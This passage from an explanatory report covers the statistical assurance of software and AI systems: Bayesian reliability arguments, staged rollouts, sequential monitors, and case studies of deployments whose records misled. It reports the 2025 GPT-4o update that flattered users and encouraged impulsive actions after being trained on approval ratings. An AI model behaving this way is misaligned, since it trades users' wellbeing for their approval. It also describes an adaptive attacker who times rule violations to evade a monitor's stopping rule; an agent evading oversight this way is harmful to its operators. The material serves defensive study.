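An observer who starts with a stronger belief can reach a stronger conclusion. But in one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe that before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini consider other grounds for confidence, including good development practice, mathematical proofs and backup programs written by separate teams. Each helps, but they conclude that even the combination falls well short of the most extreme requirements.

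Their paper also warns against carrying a reliability figure from one environment to another. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A mechanical engineer can test a part under more stress than it will undergo in use and expect it to survive milder conditions. Software has no comparable scale of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of events that may not look extreme.

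Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still hold to this message but reject the fixed numerical limits that some readers drew from it. How much one can show depends on the system and on the evidence it is practical to collect. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt becomes whether the test setup is realistic and detects every failure, rather than whether there are enough tests.

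### Proven in use

Engineers use a proven-in-use argument to justify reusing a component that has worked well elsewhere. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) works out when the statistics behind such an argument are valid.

A program that always does the same thing with the same inputs can still have a failure rate, because its surroundings occasionally, and at random, supply inputs that trigger a fault. Schäbe and Braband use a limit theorem to show that the failures together approach a Poisson process if there are many possible faults, each is rarely triggered and independent of the others, and the surroundings stay statistically the same. In a Poisson process, events occur independently at a constant average rate, so formulas like the rule of three apply.

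From these conditions, Schäbe and Braband derive three requirements. First, the component must have worked in surroundings typical of its intended use, and any components whose records are pooled must be similar. Second, every failure must be observable and recorded. Third, the records must show how long each unit was in use and when it was out of service. Schäbe and Braband add that a component with a repaired bug usually counts as a different component. By that standard, a developer who updates a language model every few weeks would seldom have a long record for the current version.

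One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They estimate that the machines had run for roughly 50,000 hours without a recorded failure before the first incident. The lowest safety level in the main industrial standard would have required 300,000 such hours. One of the faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the danger from this fault probably grew as they became more skilled, even without any change to the machine.

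Another example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software that had worked on every Ariane 4 flight. Partly because of that record, engineers did less testing. On the first flight, in 1996, the new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration crashed the software. More flights on the Ariane 4's path would not have revealed the fault, because they would not have reached that acceleration.

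### Starting from partial beliefs

Most assessors know more than Littlewood and Strigini's observer. They may have read the design, seen test results or worked with similar systems. To use this knowledge in ordinary Bayesian statistics, they would have to turn it into a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify such a prior. With conservative Bayesian inference, they have to specify much less.

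Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, begin with a new aircraft whose makers say that it will crash at most once in a billion flights. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that this is right, and sure that the rate is at most one in 1,000 if it is wrong. The chance of a crash on the next flight is then at most

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

That is 10,000 times the makers' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Proving a lower rate would not help unless the proof also reduced the doubt.

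Flights without an accident do reduce it. For example, an assessor might be 80% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but unwilling to commit to anything more.

1. List every prior that gives 80% probability to failure rates of at most one in 100,000. The other 20% may lie anywhere above that.
2. Update each prior on the record with Bayes' rule. After n uses without failure, this multiplies the weight of each failure rate q by (1 − q)^n.
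3. Report the result from the worst prior, here the one that gives the highest chance of failure on the next use.

After 1,000 clean uses, the worst prior puts its 20% at a failure rate of about 1.1 in 1,000. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure by now, and a much lower one would add less to the chance of failure on the next use. A system with this rate has a 34% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure, so the assessor's doubt falls from 20% to about 8%. The chance of failure on the next use is then 0.08 × 0.0011 plus a small contribution from the favorable case, or roughly one in 10,000.

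*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the same procedure and notes that the constraints, not the worst prior, represent the assessor's beliefs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) likewise explains that nobody should hold the worst prior, but somebody with the same knowledge could have held it.

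The method can save a lot of testing when the prior belief is strong. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), a standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars are at least as safe as the average American driver. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer needs 69 million. This leaves open how an assessor could be 90% sure before the cars have driven that far.

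### Expanding in stages

Instead of certifying a failure rate for all time, Bishop and colleagues ask how much further a system can operate before the risk of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit. In the simplest version, the assessor has some prior confidence P that a system has no dangerous design fault at all. Let u be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far. If the next stage is k times as long as all past operation, the chance of completing it without a mishap is

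(P + (1 − P)u^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P)u).

The assessor does not know u, so they use the value that makes this chance lowest. With P = 90% and k = 5, that value is about 0.69, and the chance of a clean stage is 94%. The next table shows how much prior confidence Bishop and colleagues find is needed for 95% confidence in the next stage.

| Length of next stage, relative to clean operation so far | Prior confidence needed |
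|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 50% |
| 1 time | 82% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| 10 times | 93% |
| 100 times | 95% |

A record without failures provides much of the assessor's confidence in a short step, but confidence in a stage a hundred times as long comes almost entirely from what the assessor believed beforehand.

Suppose the coding company is 82% sure that its permission system makes it impossible for the assistant to delete a live database. After 10,000 write sessions without a deletion, it can be 95% confident that the next 10,000 will also have none. If they don't, it can double the total again, and four doublings bring it to 160,000. Each stage carries at most a 5% risk, but by the same formula the risk over all four can be as high as 14%. Going in stages lets the company stop after the first deletion, when fewer customers are exposed.

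Fleet growth also uses up the safety margin faster. With k = 5, two months of driving without a mishap support another ten months if the fleet stays the same size. If new vehicles join at a steady rate, a year without a mishap supports only about another year and a half, because the fleet drives more each month.

Under this version of the method, a single mishap removes all confidence because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on for a system that should almost never fail. They consider it unsuitable for a large fleet of cars, since even an acceptably safe design will eventually have accidents.

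The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and point out that one test car cannot sample every region where a future fleet will operate. For the coding company, more write sessions for the same experienced users might count as unchanged use, but write sessions for newcomers would not, however small the first stage is. A small first stage does limit how many newcomers can come to harm while the company learns.

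### Carrying an old record into a new domain

After a change, companies tend either to count the old record in full or to discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a way to count it in part. They consider an autonomous vehicle that has driven safely in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The vehicle and the roads stay the same, but the mix of situations it encounters changes.

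Let X_A be the unknown chance of failure per driving scenario in winter, and X_B the same for summer. The assessor commits to three beliefs:

- P(X_A ≤ ε) = θ, or confidence θ that the winter failure rate is very low.
- P(X_B ≤ ε) = θ, or the same confidence for summer.
- P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ, or confidence φ that summer is no worse than winter.

The vehicle completes n_A winter scenarios and n_B summer scenarios without failure. As before, the method takes every joint prior that satisfies the three conditions, multiplies the weight of each pair of failure rates by (1 − X_A)^n_A × (1 − X_B)^n_B, and calculates the lowest resulting probability that X_B is below a required limit.

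In the numerical example, ε is one in 10,000, the required limit is one in 1,000, θ is 80% and φ is 90%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base φ on the share of scenarios that are adverse, such as rain or poor visibility in heavy traffic. This share is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, they report 84.4% confidence that the summer rate meets the limit. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this confidence to 89.9%, after which it levels off. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

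The stated conditions do not support percentages this high. Without a winter record, one permissible prior puts 80% on a summer failure rate of one in 10,000 and 20% on a rate just above one in 1,000. The chance of 200 clean scenarios is 98.0% in the first case and 81.9% in the second, so Bayes' rule gives

(0.8 × 0.980) / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) = 82.7%.

The next table shows a joint prior that also satisfies all three conditions, and the chance of no failures over 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios.

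| Prior weight | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Chance of clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 88.7% |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 81.9% |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter | 30.1% |
| 10% | Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 0% |

The resulting confidence in summer is 84.7%, so the winter record adds at most two percentage points to the worst case, not five and a half. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios, the same prior gives only 75.5%, which is less than the assessor's initial 80%. A long winter record without failures makes it more likely that winter is unusually easy for this vehicle, and in the table's second row an unusually easy winter goes with a dangerous summer. An assessor could exclude this prior by adding a belief, for instance that a lower winter rate makes a low summer rate more likely, but would then have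 to justify that belief too.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe their method as using a weighted amount of earlier evidence, but the theorem contains no explicit weight. It counts every winter scenario in full, and the winter record affects the conclusion about summer only through the joint prior. That conclusion therefore depends mostly on φ. They give no formula for getting from shares of 14% and 9% to a confidence of 90%, and leave a more systematic link for future work.

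A short calculation shows what causal assumption φ stands for. Suppose the vehicle fails at rate a in adverse scenarios and at rate b in ordinary ones, in both seasons. Then

X_A − X_B = (0.14a + 0.86b) − (0.09a + 0.91b) = 0.05(a − b).

If adverse scenarios are more dangerous, and a and b stay the same, summer is certain to be no worse and φ should be 100%. The 10% of doubt is there because a or b may change with the season, or the assessor may have misjudged which scenarios are adverse. For example, if a is 10 in 100,000 and b is 1 in 100,000, the failure rate is 2.26 in 100,000 in winter and 1.81 in summer. But if crowds of cyclists double b in summer, the summer rate is 2.72, which is worse than winter even though the share of adverse scenarios has fallen as predicted.

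In a selection diagram, the assessor's claim is that an S points to the mix of scenarios but none points to how the vehicle handles each kind. φ is the assessor's confidence that this is true and that the new mix is milder. Stating that confidence openly is useful, and for some changes there may be good grounds for it. A company that takes a tool away from an agent can often argue that the new deployment is no worse than the old. The coding company has no comparable reason for a high φ, because giving newcomers write access increases exposure. The theorem assumes that the system stays the same, so it doesn't cover a new model version.

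### Monitoring as a stopping rule

Monitoring can protect people in a new deployment even if nobody can predict the harm rate there, as long as someone stops the system when harm begins to accumulate. But a company will want to check the log continually, and an ordinary statistical test with a 5% risk of false alarm has that risk only if the company looks once, at a time chosen in advance. Repeating the test every day makes a false alarm much more likely.

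Sequential tests avoid this problem. Suppose the company tolerates a minor violation of its rules in up to 10% of tasks and wants to notice if the rate rises to 50%. It starts a score at 1. Each violation multiplies the score by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each clean task multiplies it by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The company checks the score after every task and stops the system if the score reaches 20. As long as the true rate is at most 10%, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the risk of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/20, or 5%.

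In this simple version, a good record delays the alarm. Two violations at the start would bring the score to 25 and stop the system, but after ten clean tasks it would take six violations in a row to stop it.

The monitor in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) averages such scores over many possible violation rates, so it also reacts to moderate increases. Singh proves that, however an attacker behaves, this monitor limits the number of violations above the tolerated rate, and that the limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of tasks. With a tolerated rate of 17% and a 5% risk of false alarm, the limit is about 22 excess violations in 100 tasks and about 260 in 10,000. A test that ends when the company issues a certificate gives no such protection, because an attacker can wait until then to cause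 violations.

In Singh's experiment, an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score tried to make a tool-using agent break security rules in a simulated environment. There were 12.00 violations per run of 24 tasks without the monitor and 3.81 with it. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs and none of the 48 runs without an attack.

Much of this improvement came from the agent completing fewer tasks, 12.21 on average instead of 24.00. At the original rate of one violation in every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so stopping early accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The rest may reflect an attacker who held back to keep the score low.

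*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) points out that once a guard starts to block actions, an agent's later proposals may change, so records from before the guard was added may not predict results with it. The experiment had to measure this effect in monitored runs.

Sequential methods can also bound the risk of harms that nobody has listed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound, valid at every moment, on the chance that the next session will produce a new kind of failure. In about 97% of tests based on records of AI agents, the bound held throughout the first 3,000 sessions. Like the rule of three, it applies only to further sessions from the same source, but a company could restart the calculation for each new deployment.

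A stopping rule works only if the company sees harm quickly, can trust its records and can stop the system permanently. Singh's guarantee requires the last two conditions, and it does not cover irreversible harm that occurs before the alarm. If the coding assistant handles 1,000 sessions a day and customers take a month to notice a corrupted backup, about 30,000 more sessions will run before the score reflects the first such harm.

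## Deployed systems whose records misled

The Therac-25 and the Ariane 5 failed despite good records, and systems that learn from data have failed in similar ways. Developers usually train such a system on one part of a record and test it on another. If both parts share a flaw, the test will not reveal it.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. On one set of records, the project's neural networks reached an AUC (ranking accuracy) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But the team decided the networks were too risky to use on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

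The team's doubts came from another program in the project, which produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. But a hospital that relied on the rule would have sent them home, where their risk would have been much higher than average.

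The rule predicted deaths correctly as long as doctors kept treating asthma patients as before. The researchers wanted to use its predictions to decide who got treatment, which would have changed that care from the first day. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those with asthma had also received intensive care.

The team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but rejected them because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have rated pregnancy as protective. The logistic regression model had the same error about asthma, but the team could see the coefficient responsible and change it.

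Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people can still read. They used the project's records of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. The model again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the 1990s team had not known about the chest pain pattern because the readable program had no rule about it. The data could not show which of these patterns to remove, so that decision required medical knowledge.

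Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, though not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, which the records show. The coding company's two plans differ in the same way, since only one changes who gets write access. The pneumonia researchers found the problem before any patient came to harm, so the case shows how a record can mislead but not what happens when nobody notices.

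### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model to warn clinicians of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan researchers then tested the model on close to 40,000 admissions to their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model flagged nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

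Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases by billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Because the model also used antibiotics as an input, it could score well by picking up signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis, when a warning is of little use. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and left out alarms that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition that doesn't matter to patients.

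The drop to 0.63 is therefore not a clean measure of the effect of moving a model to a new hospital. Epic's figures relied on the assumption that its labels matched what hospitals wanted to predict.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up study that found the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

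Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own records, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

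| Health system | AUC | Alarm threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's AUC figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were a fair guide to performance. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases if it had used Emory's alarm threshold of 37. All four health systems had also adjusted the model to their own records before using it, so the study cannot show how well the model works without that step.

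The alarms may have inflated these results. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm might prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues think a large effect is unlikely, because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and the hospitals had already been using alarms from the first version. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

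### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) simulated a screening program with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained a neural network on images from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana.

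Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of the NIH's, and a network correctly identified which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861, because over 90% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH.

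Zech and colleagues scored the network on each hospital's images separately and found an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of its apparent performance on the combined images therefore came from telling the hospitals apart, which does not help a doctor who works at only one of them.

To check this explanation, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and set the pneumonia rate at each. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals, but not in Indiana. Because the researchers changed only the rates, this result is much stronger evidence about the cause than the original drop. The score of 0.931 was a good forecast only where signs of the hospital are associated with pneumonia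 as they were in the training images.

Performance dropped significantly in three of five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. In the other two, networks trained at only one hospital had somewhat lower AUCs in Indiana (0.725 instead of 0.750 for the network trained at the NIH, and 0.756 instead of 0.802 for the one trained at Mount Sinai), but these differences could be due to chance. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop there.

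### Patrols and the crimes they record

In the 2010s, several US police departments bought software that predicts where crimes will occur. PredPol, one of the best-known products, based its predictions on the type, place and time of past crimes. Police records are an uncertain basis for these predictions because, as Mukundan and colleagues note, arrests depend on surveillance and recording as well as on offending.

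In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. They then assumed that extra patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these crimes entered the records, the algorithm predicted a growing share of the city's crime in the places it had already targeted.

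This was a simulation. Oakland's police considered PredPol but turned it down, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show mathematically how a feedback loop can concentrate patrols in one district. Suppose a city has two districts, one patrol, and an urn with red balls for one district and black balls for the other. Each morning the police draw a ball to decide where to go, then put it back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color. If patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to the red district and 11% of visits to the black one, the black district gets all the patrols in the long run. Black balls accumulate faster because that district has slightly more crime and because patrols go there more often, and each new black ball makes further visits more likely.

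Ensign and colleagues applied the model to the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on its share of estimated drug use, the area with more incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with 100%.

Reports from residents reduce the problem because they come in regardless of where police patrol. If these reports and the crimes found by patrols count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols. That is close to the right share, but the calculation assumes that residents of every district report crimes in proportion to how many occur.

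The paper also proposes that if patrols spend 90% of their time in one of two districts, the police should correct for this by discarding 90% of the records of crimes that patrols find there, and only 10% of those from the other. This requires a department to know where its patrols went. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) covered 38 law enforcement agencies, and only one provided more than a few days of data on when officers were in the predicted zones.

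Evidence from real patrols is less alarming. In a Los Angeles trial between 2011 and 2013, officers received a daily map of target areas, randomly selected to come from either an algorithm or a police analyst. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's target areas had about twice as many arrests as the analysts', but they also had more crime.

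The algorithm in Los Angeles predicted burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the results might be worse for arrests or for crimes that police have more discretion to pursue. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum responds to the objection that PredPol learns from crime reports instead of arrests, and points out that the Oakland data were crime reports too. But officers are more likely to initiate reports of drug crimes than reports of burglaries.

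The trial also doesn't rule out that arrests were biased on both kinds of day, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. Nor does it rule out a bias that built up slowly in the crime records, which would probably have affected both kinds of day because the maps changed from day to day.

Feedback may also be less steady than in the urn model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime data from Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios but could subside and return when the pattern of reported crime shifted.

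Accuracy was a separate problem. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions that the company, by then renamed Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. Police had not patrolled the predicted locations, so patrols could not have deterred the predicted crimes. However, crime forecasts for one small area on one day are usually wrong, so this figure alone does not show whether an analyst would have done better.

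### A chatbot update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and described its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings, preferences and habits were compared with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the favorable test results and user data than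 to the testers' impressions.

The trial involved real users, real tasks and the version that OpenAI was about to release, so coverage was not the main problem. But the company had assumed that users' approval showed the model was good for them, and a larger trial with the same measurements would probably have given the same answer. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

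The trial was also not fully independent of the training. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward helped weaken the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial measured thumbs ratings too, among other things, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it, whether or not its answers had improved.

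OpenAI had also combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. It suspects that together they made the model sycophantic. If so, the good results for each change did not hold for the combination.

Monitoring did detect the problem after the release. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when user trials look good.

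This account comes entirely from the company, which published it four days after the withdrawal began and called its view of the causes an early assessment. It omits the size of the trial and any measure of how much more sycophantic the model became, so outsiders cannot check whether a better analysis of the same data would have caught the problem.

### Crash reports without miles

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often use public records of self-driving cars to compare companies' safety, although the data was collected for oversight and regulators did not design it for such comparisons.

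California long required companies testing self-driving cars to report their test miles and their disengagements, occasions when a car leaves automated mode, often because the test driver takes over. The companies chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, and differed in how they reported. In an invented example, company B has twice as many disengagements per mile as company A on both kinds of road.

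| Company | City miles | City disengagements | Highway miles | Highway disengagements | Disengagements per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 1 | 91 |
| B | 10,000 | 20 | 90,000 | 18 | 38 |

B looks much safer overall because it does most of its driving on highways. If the reports gave mileage by type of road, an analyst could correct for this. Even then, a company whose drivers take over at the first sign of trouble would report more disengagements than one whose drivers wait, even though it might well have fewer crashes.

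Since 2021, the US road safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The reports don't include miles driven, so they can't show whether a company has more crashes simply because it has more cars. Lin and colleagues add that early reports can contain unverified information, that several reports may describe the same crash, and that some companies learn more about their vehicles' crashes than others. A company that can detect every minor collision from its cars' data may therefore look worse than one that relies on drivers to report them.

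Studies that include mileage provide better evidence. One compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless trips by Waymo, a robotaxi company, with estimates for human drivers. The comparison is valid only if the human drivers faced similar streets, weather and traffic, and the result applies only to the conditions in which Waymo operated. By the rule of three, 7.14 million miles is also far too few to compare death rates.

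Waymo staff took part in that study, and Lin and colleagues see this as a general problem, because the company that runs a system usually has both the best data on it and the strongest interest in the result. They do not want to exclude companies, since outsiders often lack the mileage needed for any comparison, but they ask companies to publish their definitions and methods so that others can repeat the analysis. They also recommend deciding before deployment which claims the data will have to support, because nobody can recover exposure data that the company never collected.

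### How often transfer fails

One well-documented case proves that a good record can fail to carry over to new conditions. Researchers can also learn the mechanism from a case, especially if they test it by experiment, as Zech and colleagues did when they set the pneumonia rates themselves. But collected cases cannot show how common these failures are, because people seldom write about systems that kept working after a move.

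Suppose companies move 1,000 systems to new settings and 50 fail. If researchers write up 40% of the failures and 2% of the successes, they publish 20 failures and 19 successes. A reader would conclude that about half of all moves fail, when the true figure is 5%. The same 39 reports could also come from a world where half of all moves fail and researchers write up failures and successes equally often. Reading more case reports would not show which is true.

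Failures can also go undetected, which skews the published record. If the pneumonia project had used only neural networks, the team might never have found the asthma problem. The Markup (2021) observes that few independent studies of predictive policing exist because vendors have not released their raw data. Published cases therefore come mostly from deployments where someone had both the data and a reason to look for failures.

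To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to choose systems and changes before knowing the outcomes, and then report every result. Zech and colleagues reported all five of their comparisons, and Wong and colleagues reported results for all four of their health systems, including those where the sepsis model did well. Such complete reports are better evidence of frequency than single cases, but neither group chose its hospitals at random. Drops in three of five comparisons of X-ray models do not establish a failure rate for medical AI, and they are even weaker evidence about coding assistants.

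## Experiments that replay agent logs under a changed rule

Researchers can avoid the bias in collected cases if they choose a change in advance, write down what they predict from the log, and then make the change. Zhao and colleagues did this for several changes to AI agents in their AGENT-RISK project in October 2026. They needed more than off-policy evaluation, the standard way to use data collected under an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would perform. That method works only if the old rule chose partly at random, and it becomes unreliable over long chains of actions.

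### Reweighting an old log

Suppose the coding company's assistant asks for permission before a random half of all risky edits, and the company wants to know what would happen if the assistant asked before 90% of them. The log holds 1,000 risky edits.

| Assistant's choice | Edits | Harms | Probability, old rule | Probability, new rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked first | 500 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
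| Did not ask | 500 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The weight is the probability of the choice under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. Counting each harm with its weight gives an estimated harm rate of

(1.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20)/1,000 = 1.3%,

compared with 2.5% in the log. This assumes that users will not hand over different work once the assistant asks more often.

The estimate is sound because the assistant chose at random whether to ask before an edit. If it had asked mainly before edits that looked dangerous, apparent danger would be a confounder, and the company would need a separate weight for each level of apparent danger. The method also needs coverage, because no weight can replace missing data on a choice the assistant never made.

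When a session contains several decisions, its weight is the product of the weights of all of them:

w = ∏_t π_new(a_t | h_t) / π_old(a_t | h_t).

Here a_t is the action at step t, h_t is everything that happened before it, and π is the probability that a rule gives to the action. Suppose every session has 20 risky edits. Under the new rule, the assistant would ask every time in 0.9²⁰ = 12% of sessions. Under the old rule, it did so in about one session in a million, and each such session would get a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. A log of 200,000 sessions from the old rule probably contains none of these sessions, although they would make up 12% of sessions under the new rule.

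The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted sessions that would give a similarly precise estimate, calculated by dividing the number of logged sessions by the average squared weight. For one decision, that average is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. For 20 independent decisions it is 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800, so the effective sample size of the 200,000 sessions is about ten. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) derives the same exponential growth for a similar example. A possible remedy is to weight each intermediate result only by the decisions that came before it, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that this does not always help.

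In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used real patient records to evaluate a computer-generated rule for treating sepsis, with up to 20 decisions per patient. The rule always prescribed one treatment in a given situation, so a patient whose doctor departed from it even once got a weight of zero. The simplest estimates of the rule's value varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to +100.

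Even two decisions per patient can leave too little usable data. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients with two treatment decisions each and found an effective sample size of 0.21%, or about 94 patients. Rhee therefore fitted a model of the outcomes instead of using weights. By one measure, a treatment rule learned from the data appeared to do better than the doctors (p = 0.0002). But the measure partly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the part that their initial condition predicted, the advantage shrank by three quarters and could have been due to chance (p = 0.29).

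Agents based on language models are even harder to evaluate this way, because they choose among all possible texts instead of two or six options. *OTROPE* (2026) notes that long responses make the weights hard to estimate and highly unstable. The old model may also give almost no probability to what a new model would write, so coverage fails. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, instead train a simulator on the log and let the new agent act inside it. This avoids the weights, but the simulator's errors can still carry over from one step to the next, and it learns only from the old log.

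### The first deviation from the log

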